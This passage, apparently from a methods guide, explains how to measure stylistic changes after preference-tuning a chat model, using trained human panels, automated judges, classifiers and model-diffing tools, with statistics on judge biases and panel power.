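The typical error measures repeatability as the standard deviation of an assessor's two scores for the same refusal, pooled over the three refusals. Tang and colleagues instead divided each wine taster's standard deviation by the average score, and reported results below 10% for every taster. A 10% limit would be too strict for a reading panel, because many model answers score close to zero. For example, scores of 1 and 2 for the same refusal differ by only one point, but their standard deviation is 47% of their average.

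F measures discrimination. For one assessor who scores every sample $r$ times, it is

$$F = \frac{r \times \text{variance of the sample averages}}{\text{variance of repeated scores}}$$

Assessor 1's averages for the three samples are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, which have a variance of 6.25. Multiplying that by the two repeats and dividing by the error variance of 0.33 gives an F of 37.5. With three samples and two repeats, F has to exceed about 9.6 to be significant at the 5% level, so assessors 1, 2 and 3 pass easily and assessor 4 fails.

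Agreement requires an analysis of the whole panel. An analysis of variance splits the differences among the 24 scores into four parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + \text{assessor} + \text{sample} + (\text{assessor} \times \text{sample}) + \text{error}$$

The assessor term covers a general tendency to score high or low, which is harmless when everyone rates both models. The assessor-by-sample interaction shows whether assessors see different gaps between the samples. Each part has a mean square ($MS$), which is its sum of squared deviations divided by the number of values free to vary. The panel's discrimination and disagreement are then

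$$F_{\text{sample}} = \frac{MS_{\text{sample}}}{MS_{\text{interaction}}} = \frac{21.3}{3.24} = 6.6 \qquad F_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{MS_{\text{interaction}}}{MS_{\text{error}}} = \frac{3.24}{0.75} = 4.3$$

Both are significant (p = 0.03 and about 0.015). The panel can tell the refusals apart, but its members disagree about how much the refusals differ.

Assessor 4 accounts for 55% of the interaction and assessor 3 for 3%, even though assessor 3 uses less of the scale than assessors 1 and 2. Assessor 3's low share is misleading, because assessor 4's flat scores pull the panel average towards the middle, where it happens to match assessor 3's scores. Without assessor 4, assessor 3 accounts for 65% of the remaining interaction. In a small panel, the team should therefore check discrimination before agreement.

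Removing assessor 4 raises the panel's F for samples from 6.6 to 21.6. Assessor 3 can stay because their scores are very repeatable and put the refusals in the same order as the other assessors' scores do. More practice with the reference samples might widen assessor 3's range of scores. The team could also standardise each assessor's scores.

Disagreement about the order of samples is more serious. In López-López and colleagues' panel of 14 olive tasters, one gave a sample the highest score for red skin while another ranked it second from last. If two readers disagreed this way about lecturing, one of them might be counting safety warnings as lectures, and the panel would have to clarify its definition.

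An assessor's problem can also be confined to one attribute. The olive panel scored 33 attributes in three sessions, and most of the tasters who stood out did so on only one, so retraining could concentrate on that attribute. Lee and colleagues did this while training their latte panel, giving extra feedback and practice with reference samples to anyone whose ratings were inconsistent.

A low F doesn't always mean an assessor is poor. The olive panel distinguished the samples on only 12 of its 33 attributes, perhaps because the olives were alike on the others. The check requires samples that are known to differ, and the team should make them the same way it makes its screening pairs.

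Repeatability is harder to check with text than with food because assessors may remember an answer and the score they gave it. Using a new answer from the same model each time would avoid this, but the error would then include variation between the model's answers. The team can instead choose answers without memorable details and repeat them after a week, with many other answers in between.

### How many assessors a descriptive panel needs

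Recommendations for descriptive panels range from 6 to 15 people, with little data behind them. *How many judges should one use for sensory descriptive analysis?* (Heymann, Machado and colleagues, 2012) used data from three earlier studies of red wine to test how small a panel could be before its results became unstable. Each study had 14 to 22 trained judges, who scored the wines three times for 20 to 30 attributes. The researchers drew random subsets of these judges and found that a panel generally seemed to need at least 8, and preferably 10, though the number varied somewhat between studies.

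*Classical Descriptive Analysis* similarly gives the usual panel size as 8 to 12 assessors, with three repeats, and notes that fewer may be enough when the differences are large. Panels with less training need more members. *How many assessors are necessary for the Optimized Descriptive Profile* (Simiqueli, Minim and colleagues, 2015) gives a minimum of 16 for a faster method that uses semi-trained assessors.

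With eight assessors, the invented team is therefore at the lower end of the range. In the earlier warmth example, the assessors' individual estimates of the increase had a standard deviation of 0.41, which gave a margin of error of 0.34 points. With the same spread, the margin would be 0.51 for five assessors, 0.26 for twelve and 0.22 for sixteen. Going from five to eight assessors reduces the margin much more than going from twelve to sixteen.

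These wine results show when a profile of fairly different products becomes stable, but detecting a small shift between two models could require a larger panel. Some trainees will probably also fail to qualify. If 30% don't, as happened with the supplement panel, the team needs to start with about 12 to end up with eight.

### Drift, fatigue and learning to recognise the tuned model

Assessors who pass every check in March may score differently by June, a gradual change called drift. After reading hundreds of preachy refusals, an assessor might give a 5 to a lecture that used to get a 7. If the team rated the baseline model before a half-point drift and the tuned model after it, they would mistake the drift for a change in how much the model lectures.

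Mixing both models' answers in every session largely solves this problem, because drift affects both equally. The team should also include the same few reference texts, unmarked, in every session and plot their scores over time. Panel averages can hide drift in individual assessors. In the olive panel, no attribute showed a significant overall difference between sessions, yet one taster scored red flesh very high in the first session and low in the second.

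Fatigue can appear within a single session. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked untrained participants to judge whether news texts were genuine and whether a human or a machine had written them. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when participants became more likely to call any text fake.

The exact numbers may be unreliable. Loth and colleagues report 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, or about two each, but also a minimum of five texts per participant, and these figures can't both be right. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, which also makes it hard to tell whether people became less accurate or changed how they guessed. Still, the team could easily include a few warm-up answers and keep sessions to fewer than 30 short texts.

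Assessors need shorter sessions when the texts are longer. The experts in the study of 300 articles got through only 8 to 12 articles an hour, including the time to write their explanations, and had a week to finish each batch of 60 at their own pace. To find out when its own assessors tire, the team can put pairs with a known difference at the beginning and end of each session and compare the scores.

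Assessors may also learn to recognise the tuned model, for example because it ends every answer with a question. A discrimination test is still valid in this case, because the assessors are detecting a real change, but results from different rounds become harder to compare. If d′ rises from 0.8 for one tuning run to 1.2 for the next, the second run may have changed the model more, or the assessors may have become better at spotting the same change. Retesting the first run's answers, in sets the assessors haven't seen, would help to distinguish these explanations.

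Recognition is more harmful in descriptive ratings. An assessor who notices the closing question and believes that the tuned model is the friendly one may give the answer a higher score for warmth, regardless of the rest of it. The team can reduce this risk by training assessors on other models' answers, or on instructed answers from the baseline model, and by never telling them during the test which model wrote each answer. It can also mix in answers from several other models, so that assessors aren't always choosing between two familiar styles.

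The team can measure the remaining bias with decoys, which are baseline answers with a neutral closing question added in the tuned model's style. Half the panel rates the original answers and the other half rates the decoys, and the halves swap for the next set. If the decoys score a full point higher for warmth, the assessors are responding to the closing question, so a similar increase in the tuned model's score isn't evidence that the rest of its answers became warmer.

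## Automated judges and automated comparison of models

Assessors tire after a few dozen short texts, but software can compare thousands of answers from two models overnight. Developers use four kinds of automated instrument for this, each to answer a different question.

| Instrument | Question it answers | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct counts | How often does a feature such as a table or a hedge occur? | Anything that depends on meaning |
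| Classifier trained on both models' answers | Does anything in the text reveal which model wrote it? | Whether a reader would notice |
| Automated judge with a named attribute | Which answer has more of this quality? | Every other quality |
| System that proposes attributes | What are the differences? | Changes that its prompts don't bring out |

A classifier serves roughly the same purpose as a triangle test, and a judge given a named attribute serves the purpose of a directional test. A system that proposes attributes replaces free listing, the first step in building a lexicon.

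### Direct counts

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measures how further training changes a model's behaviour. Only 14 of its 52 metrics need an automated judge. For style, a program records the length of answers and sentences, the share of answers that contain a hedge or disclaimer, and the share that use bullet points, tables or emojis. It also checks whether the first sentence answers the question directly.

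Seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were trained on mixtures of general and specialist material. After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, verbosity fell by 36% in the Llama models and 39% in the Gemma models, but by only 3% in the Qwen models. The use of bullet points, tables and emojis fell by 41%, 47% and 7%. Direct preference optimization had much smaller effects, reducing verbosity by at most 6.7%. In PRISM-X, by contrast, tuning on people's ratings made answers longer, so the direction of the change can't be assumed.

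Supervised fine-tuning also made answers more uniform in length. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained slightly on tests of knowledge and instruction-following after legal training, while its verbosity fell by 4.3%. Thede and colleagues treat such a fall as a loss, though some users would welcome it.

Word counts are easy to compute and exactly repeatable, so the invented team should start with them. But because a word can have several uses, a program that counts "sorry" as an apology will also count condolences.

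### Classifiers and tests of sameness

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, using 10,000 labelled answers from each model, and tested it on another 1,000 from each. With five chat models, it named the right one 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It was also 96.8% accurate at telling the raw version of Qwen2.5-7B from the version trained to follow instructions.

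That accuracy means the total variation distance between the two versions is at least 2 × 0.968 − 1, or about 0.94. But the versions differ by everything the developer did after the initial training, and a single preference tuning run would probably produce a smaller difference.

A high score also doesn't show that readers would notice a difference. When the researchers stripped the punctuation and shuffled the words of every answer, a classifier could still identify which of five chat models wrote it 88.9% of the time. Part of the signal was how often each model used words such as "the" and "of", which few readers would register. Other clues, such as layout, were easy to see. With all the words masked and only the layout left, the classifier was 73.1% accurate.

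The same researchers ran something close to an identical-model control, using a classifier to try to separate answers that one model had written under different randomness settings. The classifier was right at most 59.6% of the time, against a chance rate of 50%.

Simpler classifiers can also suggest what to look for. One that used only single words and two-word phrases told the five chat models apart with 85.5% accuracy, and its weights showed which phrases distinguished each model. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". A team could add such phrases to its tick list.

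A statistical test can detect a difference without any training. Gao and colleagues compare two answers position by position and count the matching tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If $\overline{S}$ is the average similarity for a type of pair, the distance between two models is

$$\overline{S}_{AA} + \overline{S}_{BB} - 2\,\overline{S}_{AB}$$

This statistic is twice the D of the degree-of-difference test, with computed similarities replacing assessors' ratings. With about ten short answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. It also detected a single pass of fine-tuning on programming examples more than half the time, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models as differing from the weights Meta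 had released.

Since the test reacts to almost any further training, a developer who has just tuned a model learns little from a positive result. The test is more useful for checking that the baseline model behind an interface is the same on the first and last days of the panel's work. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar test to the tools an AI agent chooses, and *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops versions that test for similarity within a margin set beforehand.

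### VibeCheck: a system that proposes the attributes

Counts and judges measure only what somebody has already named. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, automated the naming as well, and later systems have built on their method. They call an attribute a "vibe" and find it in four steps:

1. *Proposal.* GPT-4o reads both models' answers to five prompts at a time, normally 20 prompts per round. It lists attributes on which the answers differ, each with a low and a high end, such as "formal" and "friendly". The system keeps those that come up most often.
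2. *Scoring.* Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, act as judges on a separate set of answers. A pair scores 1 if the first model's answer has more of the attribute, −1 if it has less, and 0 if the two are equal or the attribute doesn't apply. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. The system averages the two judges' scores and rounds the result.
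3. *Filtering.* The system drops an attribute if the kappa between the judges is below 0.2. It also drops attributes with a separability below 0.05, where separability is the average score over all pairs.
4. *Iteration.* A simple statistical model uses the remaining scores to predict which answer came from which model. The pairs it gets wrong go back to GPT-4o, which looks for attributes that aren't yet on the list.

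The two filters resemble the first two tests of a good lexicon attribute, that assessors agree on it and that answers differ in it. Neither filter is strict. Even the copy-editors who labelled "slop" nearly passed the first with their best label, and the second is not a significance test. Suppose two identical models are compared on 100 prompts, and on a given attribute the judges favour each model 35% of the time and call the rest equal. The separability will be at least 0.05 in one direction or the other more than half the time. A team using such a system should therefore also run it on two identical models as a control.

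Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on real conversations from Chatbot Arena. Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more bold type and more examples, and commented less on ethics. On new pairs of answers, the attributes they found identified the model with 80% accuracy and predicted which answer the user had preferred with 61% accuracy. Guessing would give 50% for both.

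A ready-made list of ten common attributes identified the model 72% of the time and predicted preferences equally well, at 61%. Discovering attributes therefore helped to tell the models apart but not to explain what people liked. Preferences also varied with the task. Humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning answers to writing prompts but with losing answers to scientific and technical ones.

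Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck with human readers, using an earlier study in which 200 people each read 100 to 200 sets of answers by humans and by GPT-3.5. The readers' observations yielded ten differences, and VibeCheck found matches for eight. The two it missed were that GPT may fabricate facts, and that GPT sticks strictly to the question while humans digress and pick up on hidden meanings. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed these because they are weaknesses of GPT models themselves.

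Eight out of ten is a somewhat generous count because it matches the readers' observation that GPT shows less bias and harmful information with the system's finding that GPT is cautious about giving advice, which isn't quite the same thing. Human and machine answers also differ more obviously than a model's answers before and after tuning, so the result is weak evidence of how many subtle changes the system would find.

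### A larger test with known changes

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested an improved system of this kind on models with known changes. They collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 real user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the answers to each prompt, a program grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a single claim, such as "the tuned model gives shorter answers". They kept only groups that pointed to the same model at least 65% of the time.

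An automated judge then checked each claim on 500 new prompts without knowing which model the claim favoured. Kempf and colleagues report two numbers for each claim. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge finds a difference in the stated quality, and accuracy is how often that difference points to the predicted model. VibeCheck's separability combines the two:

$$\text{separability} = \text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

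The table applies this formula to some of the claims about two comparisons, one between Qwen2.5-7B and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and one between the stable and preview versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Claim | Frequency | Accuracy | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Qwen gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| Tuned Qwen invents facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
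| Tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Gemini preview uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 0.11 |
| Gemini preview uses headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.35 |

The finding about length was correct, since the tuned Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens and the original's averaged 496. Harmful advice came up on only 17 of the 500 prompts, but all 17 cases pointed to the tuned model, which would happen by chance about once in 131,000 times. The separability of the harmful-advice difference is below 0.05, so VibeCheck's filter would have removed the most important claim in the table. Automation has a clear advantage with rare changes like this one, because a panel reading 60 of these prompts would see about two such cases on average, and none 13% of the time.

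The system also found differences between the two Gemini versions that Google had not documented, and Kempf and colleagues confirmed them by direct count. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers, up from 0.7%, and formatted equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. But the claims about Gemini had an average accuracy of only 63%, compared with more than 87% for the deliberately fine-tuned models, which suggests that ordinary product revisions are harder to describe than planted changes.

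In a third comparison, the system failed to detect that a copy of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. It did report that the tuned model's answers were shorter, more repetitive and more often made up, but these were side effects.

Kempf and colleagues then investigated why. The model did assume a female user when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring out this behaviour. They drew 200 answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the original and the tuned model. A further 513 well-suited prompts gave the same result, so the answers contained almost nothing to find. A human panel reading them would have missed the assumption too. A team worried about a specific behaviour therefore needs prompts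 that could bring it out.

None of these comparisons isolates preference tuning. The Qwen and Gemma copies were fine-tuned on one behaviour, and Google's changes to Gemini are unknown.

### Comparing models with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can examine how a model represents text as it reads, instead of asking a language model to describe differences. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama 3.3 70B as a "reader" model for every answer. At each token, the reader's internal state is a long list of numbers that is hard for a person to interpret. A sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network, re-expresses this list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 65,536. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a mention of dogs or an offer of further help.

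The comparison has three steps:

1. Another language model labels each feature by looking at ten passages in which it is active and ten in which it isn't.
2. For every answer, a program records which features were active anywhere in the text.
3. It calculates the share of each model's answers that contain each feature, and lists the features with the largest differences.

The method uses the same reader model and dictionary whichever models are being compared, so a developer can use it without access to those models' internals. It was also two to eight times cheaper than asking a language model to propose differences, partly because it processes each answer only once.

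Jiang and colleagues used it to compare five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on 1,000 chat prompts. Later models discussed trade-offs more often, and from GPT-4.1 onwards they started ending their responses with personalised offers to explore a detail further. This resembles the invented example of a tuned model that ends every answer with a question.

Kempf and colleagues ran an adapted version of this method alongside their own and found the two about equally accurate. The autoencoder version gave more literal descriptions. Where the language model reported that the Gemini preview "uses tables", the autoencoder version reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to draw tables. It did not detect that the tuned Qwen's answers were only a seventh as long as before, perhaps because it records whether a feature appears anywhere in a text, which reflects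 length only indirectly.

On harmful advice, however, it did better. Its claim, which described advice that goes against common practice and comes across as an overconfident shortcut, applied to 17.2% of the prompts, with an accuracy of 96.5%. The blunter description "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to 3.4%. The definition of an attribute evidently affects an automated judge's results as much as it affects a panel's.

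The dictionary limits what this method can find. Jiang and colleagues had usable labels for only 61,521 of the features, possibly because the supplier had removed many that concerned harmful content. That could make it harder to study how models refuse.

### Errors of automated judges: order

All these systems depend on an automated judge to check their claims, and many developers also use a judge on its own to score attributes they have already named. The results from language models that worked from the experts' guide to machine-written articles show that a written definition doesn't guarantee good judgments.

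The best-documented error is that the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles in both orders. The summaries of each article were nearly equal in length, and the judges had to choose one. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge choosing at random would change the winner in 50% of pairs.

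DeepSeek's choices, however, varied systematically with the position of the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek stuck with the first position 52 times as often as with the second. When the article came last, it leaned towards the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the judges assessed one criterion at a time, letting them answer "equal" and adding a reflection step together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

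Some stronger judges show little position bias, at least on one widely used benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. On that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of choosing each position equally often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4 points off and GPT-5.4 was 8.

But an even split can hide many unstable verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model answers, counted every verdict that changed when the answers were swapped. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share was between 20% and 47%, depending on the quality being compared and whether the advertising was labelled. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was between 12% and 38%. A team scoring warmth, lecturing and formality should therefore check its judge separately on each.

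The direction of the bias also varies from task to task, so a correction worked out on one task can't be carried over to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it mostly favoured the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4 points off an even split in Norman and colleagues' test, but in *BayesJudge* it stuck with the second position in 794 comparisons and with the first in one.

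As long as each model's answers come first equally often, this bias makes differences look smaller but doesn't create them. For example, if a judge without the bias would call the tuned answer preachier in 80% of pairs, a judge that decides half of the pairs by position alone would do so in 65%. Kempf and colleagues randomised the order, but their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 12.5 points off an even split in Norman and colleagues' test. Some of Kempf and colleagues' claims may therefore be more accurate than they appear.

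### Length, family and inconsistency

A bias towards length is more dangerous than a bias towards position because balancing the order of the answers doesn't remove it. If the tuned model writes longer answers and the judge gives longer answers more credit for warmth, the team will find an increase in warmth that isn't there.

Two studies from 2026 differ on how strong length bias is. In Zarei and colleagues' first comparison, before they equalised the lengths, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The correlation between length and verdict was 0.25. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges.

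Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as judges, so the choice of judge can't explain the gap. Differences in the task and the instructions are more likely reasons. Part of the 74% may also reflect real quality rather than bias, because a longer summary has room for more of the article. The team can measure the effect of length on its own task with decoys, which are baseline answers with extra neutral sentences. The extra sentences shouldn't raise the judge's warmth scores.

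Dunlap and colleagues list a tendency to favour their own answers among the known biases of automated judges. Recent evidence of this bias is thin. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the judges used by Zarei and colleagues, had also written some of the summaries, but it favoured those summaries no more than the other judges did.

The problem can also arise when a judge compares two versions of one model, because tuning can change how closely the model's writing resembles the judge's. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuning two raw models, a Llama and a Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues cut a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%. If a team's preference data contain many answers by one company's model, the tuned version may come to write like that model, and a judge from the same company might then favour it. Using a judge from a different family is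 a sensible precaution.

Judges can also apply a definition inconsistently. When Kempf and colleagues looked for answers that assumed a female user, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified one piece of travel advice as assuming a female user and another as neutral, although both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women". A newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave a different result for which model made the assumption more often on English prompts.

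Repeating the same judgment won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that scored above 0.95 for reliability on repeated runs but had the strongest position biases of all 21 judges.

Thede and colleagues reduced the room for inconsistency by giving their judge small decisions, such as whether a source supports one particular claim, and using a program to add up the results. They also repeated their analysis with several judges. The measured changes had a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points across judges, even though the absolute scores could differ. The difference between two scores is therefore more trustworthy than either score. The judges could still share an error, which only a comparison with human readers can reveal.

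The identical-model control also works for judges, but the team has to use two different answers from the baseline model. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that compared a plain answer with an exact copy of itself declared a tie every time, in either order. Order effects appeared only when one answer displayed citations and the other didn't. A judge can therefore pass a test on identical texts and still show order effects on real answers. If the tuning has changed the layout of the answers, the team should also give the judge pairs of baseline answers that differ only in layout.

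## Statistical power: a small panel against an automated judge

An automated judge can compare far more answers than a panel, and power grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose tuning has made the assistant slightly warmer, so that careful readers would judge the tuned answer warmer in 55% of pairs. If the invented team's eight assessors complete 24 directional tests, they have only a 9% chance of detecting the change. They would need about 620 tests for an 80% chance. An automated judge that gave the same verdicts as those readers would have a more than 99% chance with 2,000 pairs, which software can process overnight.

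More comparisons give more power, and a judge's comparisons are inexpensive. The case for replacing the panel also rests on the assumption that the judge's verdicts track the attribute. Whether a failure of this assumption matters depends on the kind of errors the judge makes.

### Random error and systematic error

Suppose the judge is wrong in 20% of pairs, whichever model wrote the warmer answer. If the tuned answer really is warmer in 55% of pairs, the judge will pick it in 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53% of them. The errors shrink the lead over an even split from five points to three. Because the number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of that lead, this judge needs about 2.8 times as many pairs as an error-free one, or roughly 1,700 instead of 620. Even a judge that is right only 60% of the time could detect the change with about 15,500 pairs. A cheap judge can therefore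 compensate for random errors by judging more pairs.

Now suppose the tuning left warmth unchanged but made the answers longer, and the judge tends to rate longer answers as warmer. It is right 83% of the time when the tuned answer is warmer, but only 77% of the time when the baseline answer is warmer. With a true split of 50–50, the judge is still right in 80% of pairs overall, but it picks the tuned answer in 0.5 × 83% + 0.5 × 23% = 53% of them.

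Both judges report 53%, although the assistant became warmer in only one case. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is half a percentage point, so both results are six standard errors from an even split. Collecting more pairs makes the biased judge more misleading. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, it would raise a false alarm about 7% of the time with 100 pairs, nearly half the time with 1,000, and almost every time with 10,000.

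An automated judge can find a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark two small models' answers to benchmark questions with known answers. In mathematics, Gemma 3 12B was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, a practical tie. The judges put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points ahead, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both intervals again excluded zero.

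The biology result was so far off because the judges were much worse at marking one model than the other. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. In biology, the two judges scored 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's. These judges assessed correctness, and nobody knows whether the gap would be as large for warmth. But preference tuning changes how a model writes, so a judge's error rates could easily differ before and after tuning.

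High agreement with human readers doesn't rule out a bias of this size. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that agrees with the true verdict in a fraction $r$ of cases can be biased by up to $1-r$ in either direction, because its errors may all go the same way. A judge that agrees with the panel 97% of the time could therefore have the full three-point bias.

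### What eight assessors can detect

A panel can also be biased, for example if assessors recognise the tuned model by its closing question, and reading more answers won't correct that. But if the team wants to know whether readers perceive a change, trained readers' perceptions are a closer measure than a judge's verdicts, and the panel's main limitation is its size.

Suppose each of $A$ assessors rates the warmth of both models' answers to the same $P$ prompts, with fresh answers each time. The panel's estimate of the shift is the average of all the differences, $\bar{D}$, and its variance is

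$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{PA}$$

Here $\sigma_P$ is how much the true shift varies from prompt to prompt, since tuning may make personal advice warmer but not factual answers. $\sigma_A$ is how much assessors differ in the size of the shift they perceive. $\sigma_E$ covers everything else, including chance differences between answers and inconsistency in each assessor's judgments.

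If eight assessors score 60 prompts on a ten-point scale, and the standard deviations are 1.5 for prompts, 0.5 for assessors and 1.5 for the rest, the three variance terms are 0.0375, 0.0313 and 0.0047. They add up to 0.0734, so the standard error is 0.27. The true shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.76 points, for the panel to detect it 80% of the time at the 5% level. Because the team has to estimate the variances from only eight people, the realistic figure is nearer 0.79.

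Extra prompts reduce the first and last terms of the formula but leave $\sigma_A^2/A$ untouched. The table shows what this means for several designs.

| Assessors | Prompts | Pairs to read | Smallest shift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60, the same for everyone | 480 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 600, the same for everyone | 4,800 | 0.53 |
| 8 | Unlimited | – | 0.50 |
| 16 | 60, the same for everyone | 960 | 0.66 |
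| 8 | 480, with 60 different ones each | 480 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 200, with 25 different ones each | 200 | 0.65 |

The easiest improvement is to give each assessor a different set of prompts. With 60 prompts each, the panel reads as much as in the shared design but can detect a shift of 0.56 instead of 0.76. With only 25 each, it can still detect a smaller shift than the shared design can, with less than half the reading.

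The formula also applies to the earlier warmth example, where the 95% interval for the increase, 0.7 to 1.3, was calculated only from the spread among the eight assessors' averages. If all eight had read the same prompts, the interval would apply to those prompts and would be too narrow for a claim about other prompts.

For comparison, an automated judge whose ratings had the same spread and no bias could detect a shift of 0.13 points with 2,000 pairs. However, a bias of 0.13 points in the judge would be indistinguishable from a real shift of that size.

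### Ten attributes and the hours of reading

Testing the lexicon's ten attributes requires a stricter 0.5% significance level, which raises the smallest detectable shift from 0.76 to 0.99 points in the shared design and from 0.65 to 0.85 with 25 separate prompts each. If the team names three attributes in advance as its main questions and treats the other seven as exploratory, the smallest detectable shift in the shared design is 0.88 points.

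An automated judge can make up for the stricter significance level with about 70% more pairs, but the correction protects only against chance. A result six standard errors from zero is significant at any commonly used level, so a judge with a small bias on each attribute could produce ten significant results when nothing had changed.

Reading time keeps panels small. The original Qwen model in Kempf and colleagues' comparison averaged 496 tokens per answer, or about 370 words. At an assumed 250 words a minute, two answers of that length take three minutes to read. Giving 20 ratings at five seconds each takes another minute and 40 seconds. The shared design would then take each assessor 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the whole panel 37 hours. Two hundred pairs would take the panel about 16 hours, and 10,000 pairs would take one person more than 19 working weeks.

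### Rare behaviours

Some changes affect so few prompts that they barely move the average rating. For example, the judge found that the tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice on 3.4% of prompts. Even if a rating rose by eight points on those prompts, the average would rise by only 0.27, below the smallest shift in the table.

Counting cases of harmful advice works better than averaging, but 60 prompts are still too few. About one time in eight, they produce no cases. If the team predicts that the tuned model will be the one giving harmful advice, it needs at least five cases, all from that model, for a significant result. Sixty prompts produce five or more cases only 5% of the time.

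About 200 prompts would include at least five cases 80% of the time, and eight assessors can cover that many if each reads 25 different prompts. Much of the panel's weakness with rare behaviours therefore comes from having everyone read the same prompts, and the rest comes from its small size. If the behaviour occurred on one prompt in 1,000, the panel would probably miss it under any practical design, while a judge that compared 10,000 pairs would find about ten cases.

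### Using the panel to correct the judge

The team can combine the judge's volume with the panel's judgement. The judge rates a large number of pairs, the panel rates a small random sample, and the judge also rates that sample, which reveals how far its ratings are off on average. The team then subtracts the average error from the judge's overall result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method. For an average, the estimate is

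$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{f}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f_j - y_j\right)$$

where $\tilde{f}_i$ is the judge's rating of a pair that only the judge has read, and $f_j$ and $y_j$ are the judge's and the panel's ratings of a pair that both have read. The variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n}$$

The first part is tiny because $N$ is large. The second depends on how much the judge's error varies from pair to pair, not on its average. A judge that always rates the increase in warmth exactly 0.6 points too high is as useful as a perfect one once the team knows about the error.

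Suppose the judge rates 2,000 pairs and the average increase in warmth is 1.4 points. The judge and the panel both rate another 200 pairs, where the judge's average is 1.5 and the panel's is 0.9. The judge is therefore 0.6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 0.8. Assume for now that the assessors all perceive the same shift on average, that both sets of ratings have the spread used earlier, and that the correlation between them is 0.7.

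| Method | Estimated increase in warmth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 1.40 | 1.31 to 1.49 |
| Panel alone, 200 pairs | 0.90 | 0.61 to 1.19 |
| Corrected judge | 0.80 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| Corrected judge with weighting | 0.84 | 0.62 to 1.06 |

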